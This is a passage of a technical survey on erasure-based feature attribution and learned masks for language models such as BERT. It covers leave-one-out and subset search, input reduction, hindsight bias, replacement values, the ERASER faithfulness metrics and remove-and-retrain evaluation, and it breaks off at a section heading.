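# Erasure-based feature importance and learned masks over the hidden states of language models

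## Removing a part to see whether it matters

Erasure is a way to explain a trained neural network's output by removing part of its input or internal state, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes. If the output barely changes, the part counts as irrelevant to that prediction. Researchers have applied erasure to language-processing networks since 2016, at first removing one word or one number at a time. Later methods use an optimiser to learn a mask, which is a list of numbers (one per part) that determines which parts to keep and which to replace. Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind BERT and the large language models that followed it.

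### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates each token's vector using a weighted sum of other tokens' vectors, and the network computes new weights for every input. Several attention heads do this in parallel. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately.

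The hidden state $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the network's vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$. If the starting vectors count as layer 0, a 20-token sentence in a 12-layer model has 13 × 20 = 260 hidden states. By layer 6, attention has added information about the rest of the sentence to the hidden state at the position of the word "bank", so removing that hidden state is a different experiment from removing the word from the input. An internal part that can be removed, such as a hidden state, neuron, attention head or connection, is called a component, and erasing a component is called ablation.

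Much of the work on masks uses BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google in two sizes. The base model has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and hidden states of 768 numbers. The large one has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. In pretraining, the researchers took about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid or altered most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals. (This masking is a training exercise and is different from the masks that explain predictions.) The network also learned to tell whether one passage followed another. Fine-tuning then adds a small output layer to the pretrained network and trains the whole thing further on labelled examples of a single task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative.

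BERT's inputs contain two kinds of token that don't represent words. A classification token, CLS, starts every input, and in a classification task the output layer uses only the final hidden state at that position. A separator token, SEP, separates pieces of text, such as a question and the passage that contains its answer. Both have hidden states in every layer, which a mask can keep or replace like any others.

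### What an attribution is

An attribution is a score for how much a part contributed to a given output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) applies this definition to input features, training examples and internal components. It groups attribution methods by whether they perturb the parts, take gradients, or fit a simple linear model around the prediction.

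A part's contribution to a prediction can be defined only by comparison with something else. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a score holds only relative to a reference input and a few other choices that papers often leave unstated. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two explanations that disagree can both be computed correctly if they measure different quantities.

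Erasure at least makes the comparison explicit. Let the input be $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and let $f(x)$ be the number to explain. For a classifier this is usually the probability of the predicted class. For a model that writes text it can be the log-probability of the response it gave. For any set $S$ of positions, let $x_{-S}$ be the same input with every part in $S$ swapped for a replacement value, such as a vector of zeros (the choice of value affects the result). The effect of the removal is

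$$\Delta(S) = f(x) - f(x_{-S}).$$

A positive value means that removing the part lowered the output. Covert and Lundberg (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that many explanation methods remove features in this way, but differ in how they remove them, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise the results.

The simplest summary is leave-one-out erasure, which removes each part while keeping all the others in place and reports $\Delta(\{i\})$ as its score. This takes $n$ runs in addition to the original one, which is little computation for a film review but a lot for a long prompt. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates all $n$ scores with a number of model evaluations that depends on the tolerated error but not on the length of the prompt. The algorithm needs a stability assumption, roughly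 that the model's higher-order responses to fading tokens out die away quickly, and the paper's measurements on the small model Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with it.

Subset erasure removes sets of tokens together. One version searches for the largest set $S$ with $\Delta(S)$ close to zero, leaving a small input that gives the same prediction. Another searches for the smallest $S$ whose removal changes the predicted label. In both cases, an input of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ candidate subsets, or 1,048,576 for 20 tokens.

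### Necessary parts and sufficient sets

A part is necessary if removing it while keeping everything else changes the prediction. A set of parts is sufficient if keeping only that set preserves the prediction. Leave-one-out erasure tests for necessary parts, and searching for a small part of the input that preserves the prediction tests for sufficient sets. The two tests may pick out different words.

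A part of the input can matter even if removing it alone doesn't change the output. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive if it contains "great" or "superb", and 0.50 if it contains neither. In the review "a great cast and a superb script", either word is sufficient for the 0.95, so neither is necessary, and removing just one leaves the output unchanged. Leave-one-out therefore gives both words a score of 0, the same score it gives "cast" and "script". Yet removing both "great" and "superb" lowers the probability by 0.45, to 0.50.

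It helps to set this next to a classifier that gives 0.95 only if both words are present.

| | Either word is enough | Both words needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Output with one word | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Output with neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out score of each word | 0 | 0.45 |
| Effect of removing the pair | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.225 | 0.225 |

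The leave-one-out scores add up to 0 in the first column and 0.90 in the second, although the total effect to share out is 0.45 in both. The last row shows a popular fix, the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the change a part makes over the different combinations of other parts that might be present. Both words get nonzero values, but the values are the same for two classifiers that work differently, so they can't show whether the words stand in for each other or depend on each other.

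Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, use the example of a rule-based model that scores the taste of a beer. For the review "Tastes good, refreshing", either "good" or "refreshing" leads to a score of 0.6 without the other. The review therefore has two minimal sufficient subsets (sets of words that are enough to produce the score, but would not be if any word were removed), one with "good" and one with "refreshing". Many methods are designed to return only one of them.

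Definitions of "necessary" vary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features necessary only if removing it brings the prediction close to the baseline, the average output with every feature removed. By that stricter standard, "great" and "superb" are necessary as a pair. Intuitions from logic don't help much. In logic, if $x$ is necessary for $y$, then $y$ is sufficient for $x$, but *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes that this inference fails for causes.

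This kind of redundancy also appears in trained models. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) took classifiers that attend over the sentences of a document and erased the sentence with the highest attention weight. On each of four datasets, the decision stayed the same for more than 84% of test documents. They suggest this is probably partly because several sentences in a question about sport are each enough to label it "sports". Still, they found the result surprising, since these documents typically had ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy has a similar effect in teams of language-model agents. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), leave-one-out gave a score of 0 to an agent role with a reference score of 3.0 in a redundant workflow. Scores also fall to 0 when each agent has an identical clone, because the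 clone does the missing agent's work.

Subset erasure catches these cases because it removes the pair together. However, it requires a much larger search and risks hindsight bias, the error of concluding that a model ignored a part because the part can be removed without changing the output.

### Where the method came from

By 2014, computer vision researchers were erasing parts of images by covering patches with grey squares. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) introduced erasure for language in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased single dimensions of word vectors, hidden units and whole words, and measured how each erasure changed the likelihood of the correct label.

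Their importance score is a relative change. Let $S(e,c)$ be the negative log-likelihood that the model assigns to the correct label $c$ of example $e$, and $S(e,c,\neg d)$ the same quantity with dimension $d$ set to zero. Averaged over the set of examples $E$, and with the sign chosen so that harm is positive, the importance of $d$ is

$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e,c,\neg d) - S(e,c)}{S(e,c)}.$$

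The paper prints the two terms of the numerator in the opposite order, which would give useful parts negative scores. This must be an error, because no score could then exceed 1, and the paper's tables list "masterpiece" at 104 for one sentiment model and give words whose removal helped scores between 0 and −1.

Because the score is divided by the original negative log-likelihood, a confident model gets much larger scores for a similar drop in probability. If a removal takes the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.50, the score for that example is about 5.6. If it takes the probability from 0.99 to 0.50, the score is about 68. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues, comparing architectures, found that their most accurate network was the most sensitive to sentiment words.

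Because the score is based on the correct label rather than the label the model chose, it can also find words that mislead the model. One of the most negative scores went to "skip" in the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", meaning the model did better without the word.

Li and colleagues trained small networks on eight word-level tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, named-entity recognition and word-frequency prediction, using 50-dimensional vectors from GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained word vectors. Dimension 31 dominated the importance scores on almost all the tasks. When they removed it and retrained, dimension 26 became dominant, and importance spread over most of the other dimensions only after they removed both. Accuracy did not fall overall. Part-of-speech tagging rose from 91.2% to 91.4%, five other classification tasks also gained slightly,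 and word shape fell from 25.6% to 25.0%. However, the error in predicting word frequency rose from 0.349 to 0.413, which is consistent with the values in both dimensions correlating with how common a word is.

So dimension 31 was important to the first network but dispensable for nearly all the tasks. Both can be true because erasing a part from a fixed network tests whether that network relies on it, whereas erasing the part and retraining tests whether the same information, or something as good, is available elsewhere. Most methods that learn masks for an existing model keep the model fixed, so their results are evidence about what that model relies on.

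Li and colleagues also scored hidden units layer by layer. In the higher layers, importance was generally lower and more even across units, and they concluded that the final decision is more robust to a change in any one dimension there. As the two-word example suggests, such low scores can be misleading, because redundant units each score near zero under leave-one-out, however much the network depends on them jointly.

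### Erasure as a yardstick for other scores

Many attribution methods score parts of the input or network without removing them. Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which measures sensitivity to very small changes and needs only one or a few passes through the network. Attention-based methods use the weights that the model has already computed. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the mask-learning method DiffMask, points out that neither approach guarantees that the network ignores the parts with low scores. Erasure has a clearer meaning because it shows what the model does without the part. Researchers therefore often presented the faster methods' scores as approximations of erasure, which made erasure a natural check on them.

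Attention weights did poorly in these checks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared them with leave-one-out scores in recurrent networks and found average rank correlations from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Serrano and Smith removed items in order of rank until the model's decision changed. In 10 of their 16 models with encoders, a gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the test documents.

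Single-word erasure is itself an unreliable standard, though. In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) blanked out the words that different methods ranked highest and measured the damage to a Chinese-to-English translation. The leave-one-out ranking did the most damage when they blanked one word, but a gradient-based ranking did more when they blanked two or more. Jain and Wallace also compared attention with leave-one-out. Where two words did the same job, each would have had a leave-one-out score near zero however much attention it received, so some of the disagreement they found may come from leave-one-out itself.

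## Searching for the smallest input that keeps the prediction

Because subset erasure removes tokens together, it turns the explanation into a search problem. Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the label a classifier gives to the input $x$, and let $x_{-S}$ again be the input with the tokens in $S$ removed. The search looks for

$$\max_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}} |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{y}(x_{-S}) = \hat{y}(x),$$

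and the tokens outside $S$ are then the smallest sufficient set. Some versions also require the probability of the label to stay above a threshold.

The direct method tries the possible sets of kept tokens, smallest first, running the network once for each. A 10-token input has 1,024 subsets, a 25-token input has about 33.6 million, and a 150-token paragraph has about $10^{45}$. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) could typically search exhaustively only on sequences of 10 tokens or fewer. To get exact solutions to compare with learned masks, De Cao and colleagues used a small recurrent classifier and sentences of up to 25 words, which covered 54% of their film-review data.

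*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set under a fixed replacement value is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in $n$. The paper also proves that it is NP-hard to get within a factor $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest size, for any $\epsilon > 0$. Keeping the whole input already gets within a factor $n$, so no fast method can guarantee much better unless P = NP.

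A weaker goal is to find a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set, even if a smaller one exists elsewhere in the input. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that this is also intractable for a single prediction when sufficiency depends on a whole sample of replacement values. These are worst-case results, and practical methods don't guarantee finding such a set.

### Greedy removal, gradients and beams

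Greedy removal tries deleting each token separately, deletes the one whose removal hurts the prediction least, and repeats with the remaining tokens. Deleting all $n$ tokens this way takes $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = n(n+1)/2$ model runs, or 210 for 20 tokens and 11,325 for 150.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, delete tokens in this way until none remain, then put them back in reverse order until the model's confidence reaches the threshold again. They keep deleting after confidence first falls below the threshold because it can recover as more tokens are removed. Removing any single token from the resulting set drops confidence below the threshold, although removing two at once might not.

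These methods work backwards from the full input because a forward search can miss words that only matter together. In the earlier example, the classifier needs both "great" and "superb", so adding either word to an empty review changes nothing, and a forward search can't distinguish it from "cast". A backward search starts with both words present, so removing either one lowers the output.

Carter and colleagues then remove the first set and look for another in the remaining tokens, repeating this until the tokens left no longer support the decision. This gives two one-word sets if either "great" or "superb" is enough, and one two-word set if the classifier needs both. The method can therefore distinguish these two classifiers even though their Shapley values are identical. In one beer review, they found three separate sets that were each enough for a positive prediction about aroma.

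Gradients make each greedy step cheaper. If $e_i$ is the embedding (the starting vector) of token $i$, then

$$g_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

estimates how much the output would fall if $e_i$ shrank to zero, assuming that the model is roughly linear over that distance. One forward and one backward pass give $g_i$ for every token, so a full reduction of 150 tokens needs about 150 such pairs of passes. For large images, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes a version that removes $k$ pixels per gradient, which cuts the count to about $n/k$. The result is still sufficient, but may be larger than the set that the slower search would find.

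Beam search keeps several partly reduced inputs at each step, so a poor early deletion does less harm. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, used it to rank words instead of choosing a subset. Their sentences averaged 19 words, which allows about $10^{17}$ orderings. They measured the average drop in the predicted probability as they removed the highest-ranked words one by one. The drop was 0.740 for beam search, 0.682 for LIME (which fits a linear model around the prediction), and 0.509 for leave-one-out. Keeping more than 10 candidates helped little.

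More elaborate methods don't always find better subsets than random search, which tries random subsets and keeps the best. Hase and colleagues compared them, giving each method about 1,000 passes per explanation, and only one consistently beat random search. It runs ten parallel searches, each of which makes small changes to a random starting subset and keeps the improvements. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, keeping only the tokens that LIME chose lowered a standard BERT model's confidence by 20.0 points on average. Keeping the tokens chosen by a gradient descent search lowered it by 17.6 points, while keeping those chosen by random search raised it by 1.5 points, even though most of the text was missing.

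### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had found the same effect three years earlier using a procedure they called input reduction. It repeatedly removes the least important word, by the gradient estimate above, for as long as the prediction stays the same. They applied it to three tasks, each with its own network:

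- SQuAD, where the model answers a question by selecting a span of a paragraph;
- SNLI, where it decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither;
- VQA, where it answers a question about an image.

They shortened only the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image intact. They added a beam search of size five to find the shortest possible versions.

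One SQuAD paragraph describes how Tesla used $100,000 that John Jacob Astor IV had invested in a lighting system to fund experiments in Colorado Springs. Reduction cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still chose the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA.

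Feng and colleagues then tested whether people could do the same. For each task, they took 200 examples that the model got right and showed the original inputs to one group of crowd workers and the reduced inputs to another. They also asked workers to choose between each reduced input and a version of the same length made by removing words at random. The table gives these results and those for the fine-tuned models described below. SQuAD accuracy is an F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers.

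| | People, original input | People, reduced input | People, reduced input after fine-tuning | Preferred reduced to random, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 | 53.70% → 62.75% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 32.37 | 42.31% → 50.62% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.50 | 50.64% → 58.94% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 63.90 | 49.87% → 56.92% |
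| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 51.85 | 61.60% → 61.88% |

By construction, the models made the same predictions on the original and reduced inputs, but people were much less accurate on the reduced inputs in most tasks. Workers preferred the reduced inputs to the random ones only about half the time.

Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence. Standard training raises the probability of the correct label on complete, sensible inputs, but does not train the network to be uncertain about fragments. Reduction gave similar results on earlier training checkpoints of the SQuAD model, so late overfitting could not be the whole cause.

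Their remedy was to fine-tune each model on its normal examples $(x, y)$ together with the reduced inputs $\tilde{x}$, maximising

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} \mathbb{H}\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big).$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of label $y$, and $\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, which is highest when the model spreads probability evenly over the possible outputs. The average length of the reduced inputs rose to 4.97 words on SQuAD, 2.20 on SNLI and 2.87 on VQA, while accuracy on normal inputs changed by less than one point. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths did not make the reduced inputs longer, so the benefit came from the specific fragments that reduction found.

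Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, doubted that poor confidence estimates were to blame. If they were, pretrained transformers should do better, since earlier work had found their confidence to be more accurate. Yet SQuAD questions could be cut from 11.5 tokens to 2.3 on average without changing BERT's prediction, and BERT was more confident on the reduced question in 85% of cases. The reduced questions also carried over between datasets. When a model answered questions reduced using a model trained on other data, its score was on average 46.6% of the way from its score on randomly shortened questions to its score on full ones. Training with an entropy penalty lowered F1 on other datasets by 2.7 points on average.

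Longpre and colleagues concluded that the fragments may contain useful signals that people can't read. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that reduced SNLI inputs triggered the same prediction in a second network 81.3% of the time. Still, a model that becomes more confident when a question loses most of its words is overconfident in the ordinary sense. Longpre and colleagues' evidence instead undermines the idea that better confidence estimates in general, or a penalty on these fragments, would make a model more reliable.

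### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the mistake of treating a removable part of the input as one that the model ignored. De Cao and colleagues illustrate it with a SQuAD question that Feng and colleagues had also used, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The passage names four places. The Panthers practiced at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, and the teams stayed at Marriott hotels in San Jose and Santa Clara.

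Feng and colleagues removed words only from the question. They removed "Broncos" first, and without it a reader can't tell which team the question is about. After four more deletions, the question was "Where did practice Super?", and the model still predicted Stanford University, with probabilities of 0.93 for the start of the answer and 0.90 for the end.

De Cao and colleagues ran an exact search over the question and the passage together, using the large BERT model. (A search that starts with the smallest subsets can finish even on a long input if a tiny one works.) It kept essentially nothing but the answer, "Stanford University". The faulty inference then runs as follows:

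1. Given the full text, the model selects "Stanford University".
2. Given only the words "Stanford University", it selects them again.
3. Therefore the question and the rest of the passage played no part in the first run.

The third step doesn't follow. In the first run, the model had to choose among several places, and the question may have determined its choice. In the second run, the search had removed the other places along with the question, so the model had no alternatives. The search could safely discard them only because the answer was already known. A better test of whether the model used the word "Broncos" would be to replace it with "Panthers" and see whether the answer changed to San Jose State.

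Hindsight bias is a fault in how someone interprets the search, so it can occur even with a model that makes no mistakes. The overconfidence that Feng and colleagues diagnosed is a fault of the model, and it would matter to a user who typed half a question even if nobody wanted an explanation.

For example, De Cao and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a sequence contains more of one digit than another, such as more 8s than 1s, and it was right more than 99% of the time. For 8, 1, 8, 3, 8, 1 the answer is yes, because there are three 8s and two 1s. Exact erasure keeps a single 8, and the network's prediction is still yes. That prediction is correct for the reduced input, which has one 8 and no 1s, so there is no overconfidence to correct. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network used only one digit of the original sequence, because it could not have been so accurate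 without counting both 8s and 1s.

Entropy fine-tuning would therefore not help here. It might make the search keep more words in the Broncos case, but the explanation would describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original. DiffMask instead predicts the mask from the model's hidden states, using a predictor trained on many examples.

### Pruning prompts and reasoning

Researchers now run the same kind of search on the prompts and written reasoning of large language models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) uses delta debugging, a method developed to shrink inputs that crash a program. The method splits the text into segments, tries keeping or deleting each one, and splits more finely when it can't delete any. The paper applies it to a 1,749-character worked example that showed a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. The search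 accepted a deletion only if the model produced the same formulas as before for two test inputs, and did so again on a second run.

Across six models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, an average of 65.3% of the characters could be deleted. The models needed the identifiers, listed constraints and logical expressions, but mostly not the prose. There were only two test inputs, so the deleted prose might still matter for a third input.

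Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, pruned the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Let $Q$ be the question, $A$ the answer and $R_K$ the reasoning tokens still in place. At each step, their procedure tries deleting every remaining token, deletes the one whose loss leaves the highest likelihood, and starts again. They used two definitions of likelihood:

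$$L_{\text{answer}} = \log P(A \mid Q, R_K), \qquad L_{\text{joint}} = \log P(R_K, A \mid Q).$$

The first criterion requires only that the answer remain probable. The second, which is the default, also requires the shortened reasoning to be probable. Cutting a 250-token chain to 70% of its length takes 75 deletions and about 16,000 likelihood computations. Shortening 8,000 chains took about 20 hours on eight H100 processors.

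On 1,000 school arithmetic problems, the search kept explicit equations and mathematical symbols far more often than chance, and removed pronouns and other back-references early. It also removed arithmetic in words, such as "twice" or "remaining", sooner than symbols. Under the answer-only objective, the differences between types of token shrank.

Mathematical symbols may survive pruning under the joint objective partly because the model can predict them easily, as well as because the answer depends on them. The objective sums the log-probabilities of all the remaining tokens, so keeping a surprising token lowers the total much more than keeping a predictable one, which barely changes it. Symbols are often predictable. When Singh and Hakkani-Tür pruned the most predictable tokens first, as a comparison, symbols were among the early ones removed.

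The pruned chains kept useful content. Weaker models trained on them solved more problems than models trained on chains that four other methods had cut to the same length. One of those methods used importance labels from GPT-4.

The importance ranking changed as the chain got shorter. Singh and Hakkani-Tür predicted which tokens would be pruned next using either the ranking from the previous stage of pruning or the ranking of the full chain. The more recent ranking predicted better throughout, with the largest gap at intermediate lengths. Redundancy could explain this. Suppose a chain includes the fact that a shop sold 24 clips in May and later has "48 + 24 = 72". While both copies of "24" are present, removing either has little effect on the prediction, but once one is gone, the other may be the only source of the number. Feng and colleagues saw a similar shift when reducing a question about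 a company that won a free advertisement. After a single unimportant word was removed, "advertisement" went from the highest leave-one-out score to the lowest.

A token's rank depends on which tokens were deleted before it, and a single list of scores for the full chain can't capture that. Singh and Hakkani-Tür don't present the ranks as causal explanations of the model's computation, partly because of hindsight bias. The procedure scores every deletion against an answer that is already known, and a token that can be deleted once the answer is fixed may still have helped the model reach it.

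## What is put in place of a removed part

Every erasure method needs a replacement value, because a network can't run with a vector missing. Even deleting a word replaces the original text with a different one, in which the later words have moved up one place. The smallest input that a search finds therefore depends partly on the choice of replacement.

Let $A(x)$ be the value that a part takes on input $x$, such as a token's embedding or a hidden state. Let $f(x; A \leftarrow a)$ be the output when that value is set to $a$ and the network computes everything downstream as usual. The effect of the removal is $f(x) - f(x; A \leftarrow a)$, and what this difference measures depends on the choice of $a$.

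| Replacement | Value $a$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | None (the text closes up) | What does the model output for the text without this word? |
| MASK token | The embedding of MASK | What if the model knows that a word is here, but not which one? |
| Hiding from attention | None (other tokens give this one no attention weight) | What if no other token can read this one? |
| Zero | $0$ | What if the part contributes nothing at all? |
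| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ over a dataset | What if the part takes its average value for every input? |
| Resampled | $A(X')$ for a random input $X'$ | What if the part carries information about some other input? |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is $x$ with one fact changed | Does that fact affect the output through this part? |
| Learned | The constant $a^*$ that does the least damage | How well can the model do if this part tells it nothing about the input? |

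Researchers use the first three for input tokens, the last four mostly for internal components, and zero for both. For words, they can also marginalise, which means having a language model fill the gap and averaging the prediction over the likely words.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The replacement value also affects the scores that researchers use to compare explanations. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the words that support each answer, along with two scores that are still in use. Let $R$ be the tokens that an explanation selects, $\bar{R}$ all the other tokens, and $f$ the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full input. Then

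$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = f(x) - f(x_{-R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency}(R) = f(x) - f(x_{-\bar{R}}).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the selected tokens, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, so a low score means the tokens are sufficient. Either score is negative if the model becomes more confident after the removal.

An explanation of the review containing "great" and "superb" might select only "great". If either word is enough for the classifier, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 0, which means that "great" is sufficient but leaves out other evidence. If the classifier needs both words, both scores are 0.45. An explanation that selects both words gets a comprehensiveness of 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0 with either classifier.

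For methods that rank tokens instead of selecting a set, DeYoung and colleagues averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. On a version of SNLI with human-marked words, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.437 and a sufficiency of 0.389, compared with 0.081 and 0.487 for a random ranking. Attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.583, so keeping the tokens with the most attention preserved less of the prediction than keeping random ones.

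Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, computed both scores for five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They found that removing attention layers often made the scores worse even when accuracy stayed the same.

### The out-of-distribution problem

An input is out of distribution if it is unlike the data the model was trained on. Sentences with most of their words masked are usually out of distribution for a classifier fine-tuned on whole sentences. The usual worry is that the model's output may change because the input looks strange, rather than because information was removed.

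Hase and colleagues think this argument is too weak. For any one trained model, they say, replacing the tokens clearly caused the prediction to change. A model trained on such inputs might have reacted differently, but it would be another model. They object instead that people expect a feature's importance to reflect what the model learned from data. But on inputs unlike its training data, the model's output also depends on its random initial weights and training settings.

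Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words, with each prediction explained by replacing the word with MASK. Every explanation compares $f(x)$ with the same number, $f(\text{MASK})$. BERT's pretraining included MASK tokens, but never with a sentiment label, so the sentiment data doesn't determine $f(\text{MASK})$. Suppose two training runs differ only in their random seed, and both models give "awful" a 0.98 probability of being negative. If one model gives MASK a probability of 0.50 and the other 0.90, the importance of "awful" is 0.48 in the first and 0.08 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

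Both numbers are correct measurements of their models, but a reader would probably conclude that the second model relies less on the word.

Model builders can also exploit the difference between whole and partly erased inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects partly erased inputs and changes the model's confidence only on those. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 on the task stayed at 58.2.

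### Comparing replacements, and training on them

Hase and colleagues tested which replacements are least disruptive. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, using ten random seeds each. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens for every replacement method, so any difference in accuracy between methods came from the replacement.

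The two best methods were hiding tokens from attention and substituting MASK. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than MASK. With RoBERTa on the same data, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than hiding tokens from attention. Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it fills the gaps with likely words. Perhaps a real word can mislead a classifier in a way that a MASK token can't, in which case accuracy reflects more than how unusual the input looks.

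Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds erased inputs to the training data. Each training batch includes a second copy of every example that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Ideally, the model learns to output the probability of each label given the remaining tokens, which is a sensible baseline for measuring importance.

Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. But accuracy on erased inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared.

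Explanation scores were often worse for counterfactually trained models. On SNLI, keeping only the tokens chosen by random search raised a standard BERT model's confidence by 1.5 points but lowered the counterfactually trained model's by 15.4 points. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, the comprehensiveness of random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues' explanation is that out-of-distribution inputs make it easier to find subsets of tokens that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1.

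As with entropy fine-tuning, the explanation describes the newly trained model. This is fine for someone who plans to deploy that model, but it doesn't help explain one already in use. Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that the method removes all influence of the random seed.

### Retraining after removal

Another remedy is to retrain the model after each removal. Sara Hooker and colleagues devised ROAR ("remove and retrain") for image classifiers. It ranks the features in every example, removes the top 10% from each, trains a new model on the resulting dataset and measures its accuracy. It then repeats this with larger fractions, up to 90%. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than when the same number of features is removed at random. Because each new model is trained on data with features removed, such inputs are no longer out of distribution.

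Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text by replacing removed words with MASK tokens, which preserve the length of the sentence. Redundant words can make a correct ranking look wrong. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", the model may rely on "great", but after that word is masked, the retrained model can use "liked" instead, so accuracy barely falls. The paper's recursive version addresses this by computing a new ranking with each retrained model and keeping the earlier masks in place, so "liked" should be masked soon after "great".

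The comparison covered attention weights and three gradient-based measures on eight datasets. The summary score is the area between the accuracy curves for random removal and for removal in ranked order, as a percentage of the largest possible area. No measure was consistently best. With a recurrent network, attention scored 36.5% on SNLI, while integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored −13.9%. On film-review sentences, attention scored 15.7% and integrated gradients 37.8%.

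The main objection to ROAR is that it evaluates a retrained model instead of the original. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that retraining makes their score a measure of how well a ranking method suits an architecture and task, rather than any one trained network. As with dimension 31 in Li and colleagues' word vectors, a retrained network may do well without something the original relied on. ROAR also scores a whole dataset of explanations at once, so it can't test the explanation of a single prediction.

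Masking words by their importance to the correct label can also leak that label. It removes "bad" from negative reviews, where the word is evidence for the label, but often leaves it in positive ones. A retrained model can then learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive, and accuracy may rise as more words are masked. Madsen and colleagues saw a slight rise of this kind on one question-answering task. They argue that leakage can make a good ranking look worse than it is, but can't make a poor one look better.

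### Replacing internal values

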